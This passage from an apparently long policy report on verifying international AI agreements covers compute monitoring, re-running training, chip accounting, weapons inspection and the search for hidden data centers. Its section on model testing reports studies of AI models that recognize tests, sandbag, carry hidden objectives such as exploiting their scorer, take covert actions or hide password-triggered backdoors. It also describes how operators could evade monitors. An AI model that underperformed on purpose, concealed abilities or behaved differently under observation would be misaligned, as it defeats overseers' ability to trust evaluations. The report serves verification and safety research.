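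Inspectors could check the monitor by running a known training job, but only a job disguised in a similar way would have exposed this problem, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors also need more than one supervised recording, because with a baseline from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work when the chip ran it on other days.

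Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. False alarms could also be a serious burden in a large data center. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. An alarm would show only that a chip had done something undeclared, so inspectors would still have to find out what.

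Permitted work could run at full speed under this system, although the operator would have to tell inspectors about each new model or major software change and let them examine the code again. That might be tolerable for a company that serves a few models for months at a time, but it would be a heavy burden on a research laboratory that runs new experiments every day.

Power readings can also set a rough limit on how much work the chips have done. The energy a calculation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's operating speed, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore run the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips'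 declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

Under the most restrictive conditions they considered, which also let the verifier repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. If H100s behaved the same way, 10,000 of them could still hide about 4.6 × 10^24 operations over 90 days. That would exceed a cap of 10^24 operations but not one of 10^25.

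### Repeating the declared work

Each step of a training run follows from the weights, data and settings at its start, so anyone who has all three can repeat one part of the run without the rest. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a verification protocol based on this. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the operator would keep a transcript of every large training run. Scher and Thiergart say the transcript contains the training data, the settings, the source of any random numbers, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals).

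The verifier chooses some segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The operator must commit to the transcript before learning which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise the operator could prepare only those segments and invent the rest.

Sampling takes much less computation than repeating the entire run. As with missing chips, if the operator has falsified 1% of the segments, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If a run of 10^25 operations has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 takes 3% of the original computation, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s.

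Re-running a computation may give a slightly different result even when the operator is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier must either tolerate small differences, which a cheater could exploit, or require software that always calculates in the same order. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that an operator has designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running could take one to five years to develop.

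Re-running can reveal far more than power or network readings, because it can confirm the model's design, its training data and the amount of training. The host therefore has to expose its most valuable secrets to the process, even if the verifier receives only a yes or no. Scher and Thiergart assume the repetition takes place in a mutually trusted data center. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead proposes using its isolated system inside the host's own facility.

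The operator's main burdens are storage, engineering and secrecy. Ten thousand checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model would fill at least 1.4 petabytes, and the operator would also have to keep the data and the exact software. The original run could otherwise proceed normally, unless it needed slower software to make its results repeatable.

States could start sooner by letting inspectors read the code. Scher and Thiergart cite this as a case where more access can make up for immature technology. Re-running the code gives stronger evidence, because it has to reproduce a result the operator committed to beforehand.

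### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the operator reports what every chip has been doing, and the verifier checks each part of the report with whatever method suits it, so no single method has to cover a whole data center. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The table gives an invented example for 10,000 H100s over 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours.

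| Declared use | Chips | Chip-hours | Main evidence | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1,000 | 2.2 million | Power readings and seals | None if the seals hold |
| Text service in 40 groups of 128 | 5,120 | 11.1 million | Bandwidth limits | Training within one group, or with very little communication |
| Several permitted training runs, 10^25 operations in total | 3,880 | 8.4 million | Re-running of random segments | About 1.4 million chip-hours |

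The last row has a gap because re-running confirms that the declared training took place, but not that it used all of the chips' time. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.4 million would be enough for a hidden run of 2 × 10^24 operations. As with power readings, the operator could claim that inefficient software slowed the declared training to 33% of peak speed, at which it would fill all the time. The verifier could check this by timing the repeated segments on identical chips, but the operator might have made the declared code slow on purpose.

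Scher and Thiergart point out that bandwidth limits avoid this dispute. If a group of chips can't communicate fast enough to join a large run, it doesn't matter how efficiently the group did its declared work. An operator could reduce the unexplained time by putting as many chips as possible behind bandwidth limits, so that only the rest need to be checked by re-running their work. But training methods that need little communication between chips weaken this argument, so the verifier may also want power readings from the bandwidth-limited groups.

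The records must tie each job to particular chips and times. Otherwise an operator could present one genuine training run as the work of two clusters and use the second cluster for something else. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would record enough network traffic to identify each calculation and the hardware that performed it.

### What a limit on training misses

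Even if inspectors could measure training compute exactly, it would be an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer under a cap of 10^25 operations could, in just over two years, train a model that would need 10^26 today. Scher and Thiergart also expect that high compute will not always mean high danger, since some large runs may eventually be safe if developers can make a strong case for them.

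Developers can also improve a model greatly after its initial training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Most of the computation runs the model, and only a small part updates its weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not stop this kind of training, or methods that update only a small add-on to the model. Power monitoring might detect the updates, but the test with disguised add-on training shows how difficult that can be.

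To close the gap, MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model. Under the assumptions used here, one group of 128 H100s could perform that many operations in 23 days without communicating with any other group. Inspectors would need power monitoring, re-running or access to the code to verify such a limit, because they could not detect a violation by capping the group's external bandwidth.

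A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. According to Rahman, this extra compute can partly substitute for a larger training run. Limits on training would not cover this use of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that keeping chips in smaller groups could at least restrict the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits per weight, so it would run very inefficiently on groups of four with slow connections between them. This restriction would also slow down every permitted use of a large model.

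*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that neither total training compute nor the split between training and inference is enough to judge compliance. If an agreement allowed only approved models, or banned particular uses, the verifier would need to know which model produced each output. This would require records of individual inputs and outputs, including those of ordinary customers, and the ability to repeat a sample of them.

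## Can inspectors check how a model or an autonomous weapon behaves?

Some rules would limit what an AI system does rather than how much computing goes into it. States might agree not to release models that can help someone make a biological weapon, or not to let weapons attack without a person's approval. Access helps less with these rules than with limits on computing, where inspectors who can reach the chips can count them. A model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody yet knows how to work out from them how it will respond to every possible request. Even inspectors with a complete copy have to try some requests and generalize from the answers. A weapon's owner can also replace its software after the inspectors leave.

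### Is the tested model the one in use?

Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in testing another state's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping each side's secrets from the other, and designing tests that measure what matters.

A dishonest state could submit a harmless model for testing and run a dangerous one. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart would compare the code and weights used in the test with those used in training or deployment. They would verify both with confidential computing, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a state. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, describes an alternative that relies less on the AI chip. Network equipment would record a hash of all the data entering the host's machines, so the host could later show that it had loaded the approved model.

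Even a small update changes a model's hash, so an agreement would have to define which updates require a new test. Identical weights can also behave differently if the operator gives the model new instructions, connects it to other software or lets it compute for longer on each problem. The Oxford report therefore suggests that the host declare an "inference plan", which could specify the model, the hardware, the kinds of request permitted and the amount of computing allowed for each request.

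To check that the host follows the plan, the verifier could rerun a random sample of the requests recorded in real use and see whether the approved model gives the same answers. By the rule of thumb for missing chips, about 300 checks would give a 95% chance of noticing that another model had produced 1% of the answers. If the other model had produced one answer in a million, the verifier would need about 3 million checks for the same chance. Sampling can therefore expose a wholesale substitution, but probably not a dangerous model that a government uses a few times a year.

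The host might also run a copy somewhere else. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and 16 H100s have enough memory to run it. A hidden running copy is therefore much harder to find than a hidden training run, which needs thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart see promise in never letting the weights leave a well-secured data center and monitoring that site closely. This would have to start before the model is finished, because inspectors who arrive later can't tell whether someone has already copied it.

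### Testing without exposing secrets

The host fears that inspectors will steal the model. The verifier also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a host that knew them could train the model to pass. Questions about weapons might also reveal what the verifier's own experts know. The Oxford report advises states to develop their own tests and keep at least part of them secret.

Its solution is a mutually trusted data center. The host's model and the verifier's questions would enter it encrypted, and only the results would leave. But because the questions are secret, the host can't see whether a test has a hidden purpose. A test with 10,000 yes-or-no results can carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, out of the building. That is far too little to steal the model's weights, but more than enough to steal a typical encryption key, which has 256 bits. The Oxford report suggests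 developing "meta-evaluations", methods of showing that a secret test does what its owner claims. It accepts that these might never be perfect, though they could make a dishonest test much harder to build.

Scher and Thiergart also consider letting an AI system that both sides trust carry out the tests and report only the conclusion. Such a system could check complex properties without revealing the evidence to people, but this approach depends on favorable advances in AI. The two governments would also have to verify that the testing system was reliable.

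### When a model recognizes a test

Even when inspectors can test the right model in a secure room, they may be unable to rule out a dangerous ability. A test can prove that the model has one, but a test that finds nothing may mean only that the testers used poor prompts or gave the model the wrong tools. Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing is still in its early stages and warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems.

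Tests can easily miss rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of producing one. Behavior hidden behind a deliberate trigger is much harder to find. Suppose a developer trains a model to reveal an ability only after a password of 12 random lowercase letters. There are about 95 million billion such passwords, so trying them all at a million a second would take about 3,000 years.

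Models can also behave differently because they recognize a test. In 2025 Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

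*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to include more of these thoughts, and more common when they removed them. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside of testing.

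The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of outside experts, found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model gives an example. Apollo Research saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments.

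The developers in these cases wanted accurate results, but a state that wanted to deceive a verifier could train a model to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones. It could not detect sandbagging through queries alone when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

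Brief retraining worked better. When the second team trained the sandbagging models on a single correct example of the task, the models regained their full performance. Some honest models also improved, so improvement alone did not prove deception. That may matter less for a treaty that forbids a dangerous ability, because the verifier mainly needs to know whether the model has the ability, not why the ability didn't show at first. But retraining requires the weights, or at least a secure facility that will alter them for the verifier.

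Inspectors could also examine records of the model's real use, which would contain no artificial clues that it is being tested. However, the records would contain private requests from customers or, in a government's case, from soldiers and officials, so the host would probably want software to check them without anyone reading them.

### Queries, weights and training records

More access helps inspectors find some hidden properties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to identify the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model queries, failed.

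This was one experiment with one model, and the model's makers had not designed the hidden objective to survive inspection by another state. It still suggests that inspectors who are only allowed to ask a model questions are in a weak position. The table compares the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the verifier can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model responds to the requests the verifier thinks of | Triggers, deliberately poor performance, and whether the host uses another model elsewhere |
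| Weights | Whether the hashes match; internal signs that the model recognizes a test; abilities that return after brief retraining | Well-made triggers, and the meaning of much of the internal activity |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped the model | Training that the host left out of the records, and effects that nobody expected |
| Staff | What the developers intended, which results worried them, and whether other versions exist | Anything known only to a few loyal people |

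Researchers who have a model's weights can change its internal activity and observe how its behavior changes. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with recognizing a test in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and misconduct in the tests became somewhat more common. A verifier could use the same technique to estimate how much of a model's good behavior depends on noticing the test. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some simple kinds of network, a developer can hide a trigger that nobody could find with a realistic amount of computing, even with the weights. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover today's large models, but it gives verifiers a reason not to treat a search of the weights as conclusive.

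Inspectors could find a trigger in the training records, since the developer needs examples to teach it. The host would try to leave those examples out, but if the verifier re-ran the segment where they were used, the result would not match the next checkpoint. Choosing the right segment is difficult because a developer can teach a trigger in a short final stage. If that stage makes up 0.1% of the segments, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of it. Inspectors should therefore re-run the last stages of training in full and sample the rest.

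Staff may know things that no file contains. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking claims about models and development practices, and note that both have strong precedents. The Oxford report is more cautious and considers evidence from people too unreliable to verify an agreement on its own, though useful beside technical evidence and quick to set up. A laboratory would need skilled staff to train a model to deceive inspectors, and interviews might expose them when tests of the model could not. But neither interviews nor tests can reveal a dangerous property that the developers have not noticed.

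Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could also build compliance into their AI systems by agreeing on principles for the systems to follow, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of serious work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. The verifier would still have to confirm that each model followed the principles, so the problem of testing would remain.

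### What a weapon's hardware can show

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A drone that waits for an operator's approval may contain the same camera, processor, radio and explosive as one that does not, and the difference can be a single software setting. Missile inspectors at Votkinsk could go by size, but an inspector who takes the autonomous drone apart will find no banned parts.

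Inspectors can sometimes tell from the hardware that a drone's onboard computer cannot attack on its own, because the wiring gives it no way to release the weapon. But *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a remote automated system could send the signal to fire. The drone looks the same whether a person or a program sends that signal. The design would still restrict the drone somewhat, because it would have to stay in radio contact with its base, and an enemy can jam the link.

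The Oxford report rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. It rates the verifiability of rules on computing in data centers as "no" today but "yes" after five years. The report examines four things a state might try to prove about a weapon.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot operate certain functions, such as firing | Design documents and inspection of the device | Inspection reveals the design; a remote system could give the order |
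| The device is too weak for full autonomy | Checks of its processor, memory, internal connections and power supply | Inspection reveals the design |
| The device carries an approved model | A hash of the loaded model | The necessary hardware does not exist yet |
| Each use followed the rules | Limits built into the chip, or records of each use | Limits could fail in combat; records reveal operations |

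Checking the first two claims is technically possible but politically difficult, because an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to find a way to defeat it. A leaked secret could therefore lead to defeat in war, a greater harm than the money a data center's owner might lose. States would also have to repeat the inspection in some form for every device of the same type. Equipment that confirms one fact about a weapon without revealing the rest might help, as it did for missiles under the INF Treaty, but such methods remain speculative for AI-enabled weapons.

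### Software that changes after the inspection

Even if a state allowed a thorough inspection, the findings might soon be out of date, because a device's owner can load different software after inspectors approve it. The Oxford report calls this the software update problem. An update could turn a weapon that needs human approval into one that does not, and it could be made shortly before an attack, perhaps to thousands of drones at once. Altering a missile to carry a different warhead takes a workshop and leaves physical signs, whereas a software update may leave none that an outsider can see.

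Seals and cameras work poorly here because armies have to move, repair and use their weapons. A ban on software updates would also be hard to accept, since armies often update software to fix faults and respond to an enemy's new tactics. Hardware changes are somewhat easier to discover, for example through a second inspection, a whistleblower, a spy or a captured weapon.

Engineers might eventually be able to tie a model to a device. In the least speculative version, both sides would watch the host load an approved model in a secure facility. The device would encrypt the model with its own key and produce a hash, which inspectors could check again later, even on battlefield wreckage. The verifier would never see the model itself. The Oxford report estimates very roughly that developing this method might take several years of focused work, if it is possible at all. The verifier could then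 confirm which model the weapon carried, but would still need to know how that model behaves, with all the difficulties of testing described above.

Limits built into the chip have a civilian precedent. Ordinary GPS receivers shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles. A weapon's chip could similarly stop working if it detected a forbidden use. But detecting whether a human has approved an attack is much harder than measuring speed, and few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

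### Sealed records, demonstrations and confidence-building

Another approach is to preserve evidence for later, since inspectors cannot watch a weapon in use. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a system for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The weapon or its control station would record each attack, including the data available at the time and the operator's commands. The state would keep the record but commit to a hash of it, so that it could not secretly alter the record before opening it in a dispute.

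A drone that recorded 5 megabytes of data a second during a 10-hour flight would produce a 180-gigabyte record, while a typical hash of that record takes up 32 bytes. The state could send such hashes to a neutral body every day or week, combined so that they didn't reveal what had happened or how many weapons it was operating. Storing the full records would be harder for weapons that stay active for months, since a 90-day deployment would produce about 39 terabytes at the same rate.

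The hash can't show that a record was true when the state made it. A state could fake an operator's approval during the attack, or switch the recorder off. A verifier that learned of an attack from its own satellites could ask for the matching record, and a missing one would be suspicious. The agreement would also have to define what counts as human control. Timestamps could show that an operator who approved 100 targets in an hour spent an average of 36 seconds on each, but not whether that was enough.

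Someone must eventually examine the records, and human reviewers would learn about the state's tactics, staff and equipment. The Oxford report suggests that computers might review the data without showing it to people, but regards translating the laws of war into such checks as an extremely difficult technical problem. Delaying the review until several years after a war could make the secrets less valuable. A late review might still discourage some abuses and strengthen legal norms, but it would do little to help detect violations promptly, and other states may not trust a system that lets the suspected state wait so long.

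Demonstrations are less intrusive for the host. A state could show foreign observers, without opening up the weapon, that it does not fire until an operator confirms the target. Observers would learn that the weapon can work this way and that the state has trained people to use it that way, but not what settings the state would use in wartime.

Confidence-building measures require even less. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. One example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.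 If an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake, a call might stop the other side from treating it as an attack. The caller would not have to prove anything about the drone's software, so the call would not verify anything.

Governments have mostly moved toward these softer measures. According to the Oxford report, states generally use their own systems to ensure they follow their own interpretation of the rules on AI-enabled weapons, and other countries can see very little of the process.

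### What governments have agreed so far

The most prominent commitment on military AI is the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent's account leaves its scope unclear. In a television interview quoted by Reuters, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use the technology, but also that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chooses and destroys a single vehicle might violate the first version but not the second. He also did not explain what human involvement would mean. It could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer orders an operation in which software chooses hundreds of them.

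Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, including how either would check it. If it covers only the launching of major operations, inspecting drones would not help verify it, because the evidence would be in command procedures and communications that both armies guard closely.

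The understanding extends an earlier one. In November 2024, the White House announced that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan pointed out that the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September did not amount to arms control because they had no means of verification or enforcement. Bessent's account of the new understanding gives no reason to classify it differently.

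Talks among a larger group of states have not produced binding rules either. On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention requires consensus, and JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favor of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

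The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Even a binding protocol might lack inspections, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

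## Can access find what was never declared?

Inspectors can count chips and check how they are used only in places they know about. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while parts of its secret program operated nearby. Even if a treaty let inspectors enter any building in a country, they would have time to visit very few, so to find hidden AI chips they would first need a reason to suspect a particular place.

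### From suspicion to inspection

Random visits work well for counting declared chips but badly for finding hidden ones. Suppose 20,000 buildings in a country draw enough power to run 1,000 AI chips, and one of them contains a secret cluster. Inspectors would have to visit 19,000 buildings to have a 95% chance of finding it. If other evidence narrowed the list to 40, they could visit every one.

That evidence might be a satellite image of unexplained cooling equipment, chips that left a factory but never reached a registered site, or a report from an employee. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments also look for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared sites need, and that banks flag unusual purchases of specialized hardware.

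Most of these signs could have innocent explanations, and a visit can often settle whether they do. Inspectors can check whether the building contains AI chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. Under a strict register, an unlisted cluster is a violation in itself, so inspectors don't need to reconstruct what it was used for. A visit that finds nothing clears only that building, and only if the host had no time to remove any chips beforehand.

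Small sites are harder to judge. MIRI's draft treaty originally required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a state could divide a forbidden training run among sites below that limit. Rahman warns that a regulator who found one such site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) suggests that inspectors might nevertheless find evidence at one site that links it to the others. MIRI has also tightened the draft so that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register too. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of evasion and force a violator to use five times as many sites.

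### What outsiders can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before each detection method stops working. It concludes that outsiders could find most facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody was trying to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much harder quickly. The table adds the number of operations each site could perform in 90 days, at the speed assumed throughout this report.

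| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | Very large power and cooling equipment | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; the chips and their cooling fit in a 12-meter container | 3 × 10^23 |

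Cooling equipment is the main visual clue because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use ordinary air-cooled units, which attract no attention.

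A small test of software that recognizes data centers in satellite images produced a similar result. The software identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore gives little indication of where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a large country.

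Practical searches suggest that the second task is much harder. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* project documents the largest AI sites using satellite images and permits. At xAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis, its researchers could see gas turbines that the company had installed across the state border, TechSpot reported. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss obscure sites, including many below 100 megawatts that could together hold significant computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. One hundred megawatts is ten times the size at which the image software began to fail. Intelligence agencies, though, have more information than the public sources Epoch AI relies on.

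Electricity records offer another clue, because a data center's power use stays nearly constant while most commercial buildings use less at night. Aluminum smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also use power at a nearly constant rate. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using power records together with images, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw a surprising amount of power. The verifier would normally need to get the records from the host's electricity companies, and a hostile government could order those companies to falsify them. A site that generated its own power would not appear in the records.

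Instruments placed near a suspected site might pick up vibrations from its cooling equipment, even if the site is underground. They can help confirm a suspicion, but their range is too short to search a whole country.

All these estimates get worse if the state deliberately hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site at the bottom of that range could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a month. Some disguises create new opportunities for detection. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that outsiders would be more likely to notice an underwater site during construction or maintenance than during normal operation.

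The 10-megawatt figure may be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis of public information, and that more effort or secret methods might reveal smaller sites. They also say that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment. The figure is a reasonable guide to what satellites can find when a violator is careless, but a treaty has to deal with violators who take care to hide their sites.

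### Chips with no known owner

A verifier can also start from the number of AI chips in the world and look for those that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unspecified owners in China and 3.4 million to others, including smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unexplained.

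They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very loose, since 3,200 H100s are enough for a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. It also holds only if the known owners are honest. A state could order a company to divert some of its registered chips, and purchase records would not show it.

Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't establish where it is, because the company may keep it in another country. Epoch AI tracks ownership rather than location, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. The sites it has identified hold only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

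Governments with access to sales records could do much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, nearly 100 times the 3,200 in the example above. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that there is still "substantial uncertainty" about its analysis of covert projects.

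How much the missing chips matter depends on whether the agreement lets monitored projects keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects that both governments were monitoring. But if the agreement stops those projects, even a slow covert project can take the lead.

### People who would know

A secret data center needs people to build, supply, maintain and use it. Baker and colleagues point out that the finance and legal staff who handle its contracts may know about it too. Large AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Both lists probably leave out most construction and maintenance workers.

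If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. That falls to 26% if only 30 people know, or if 300 know but fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. Governments can lower both the number who know and each person's chance of reporting by telling as few people as possible and choosing those least likely to talk.

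The table compares four ways of learning from people.

| Method | What the host must allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Regular, private contact between employees and the verifier | Informants may fear punishment |
| Interviews | Access to relevant staff and agreed subjects for questions | Staff may rehearse false answers |
| Tracking of specialists | Information about where they work, or meetings with them | A change of job may have an innocent explanation |
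| National intelligence | Nothing, although open borders and communications help | Other states may be unable to check the findings |

A reward and a secure website would not be enough for whistleblowers in a state that monitors their rooms and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the host regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building controlled by the verifier. Everyone would stay the same length of time, so the host could not tell who had made a report. An employee could check parts of the host's declaration there, and might notice that it omitted a cluster they had worked on. The two sides would agree in advance on what employees could discuss, to protect unrelated secrets.

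The host might leave out some employees or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list of employees with published research and social media, and test whether the people sent know what their jobs require. Everyone who took part in the deception would also be a potential informant.

Financial rewards have worked in other fields. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. But these whistleblowers lived under a legal system that protected them and paid them for reporting. An employee who reveals a secret government program may face prison and fear for relatives. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum as well as money, but doubt that these incentives would overcome a determined effort to involve only a few loyal people.

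Interviews can help even if nobody intends to reveal anything, because people who are lying may contradict each other or the records. Verifiers still have no dependable way to detect a well-prepared lie. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, both from MIRI researchers, also include monitoring where AI researchers work. If several leading engineers stopped publishing and disappeared from their usual employers, the verifier would have a reason to ask what they were doing. The verifier could also interview people whose skills a violator would need. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students.

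Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the host's permission, by recruiting sources, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect intercepted network traffic to reveal little about a single hidden cluster, since most of the data moves between chips inside the building. Countries without strong agencies would have to rely on others. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would have a strong interest in exposing the other.

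These methods are available now because they use established practices and need no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart rate intelligence from people, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. This means that states could start quickly, but the methods might still not find a violation in time. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program had violated a treaty for 14 years before a defector revealed it. A forbidden training run might take only 90 days, although preparing the site would take longer and involve more people.

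MIRI is confident that informants would expose a training run spread over many small sites, because the run would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one. That may be true of the largest runs, but Rahman's simulations suggest that a run of 10^25 operations would need only dozens of sites. There could also be fewer potential informants as AI takes over more engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect that people would still have to build and maintain the data centers.

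### Search for buildings or follow the chips?

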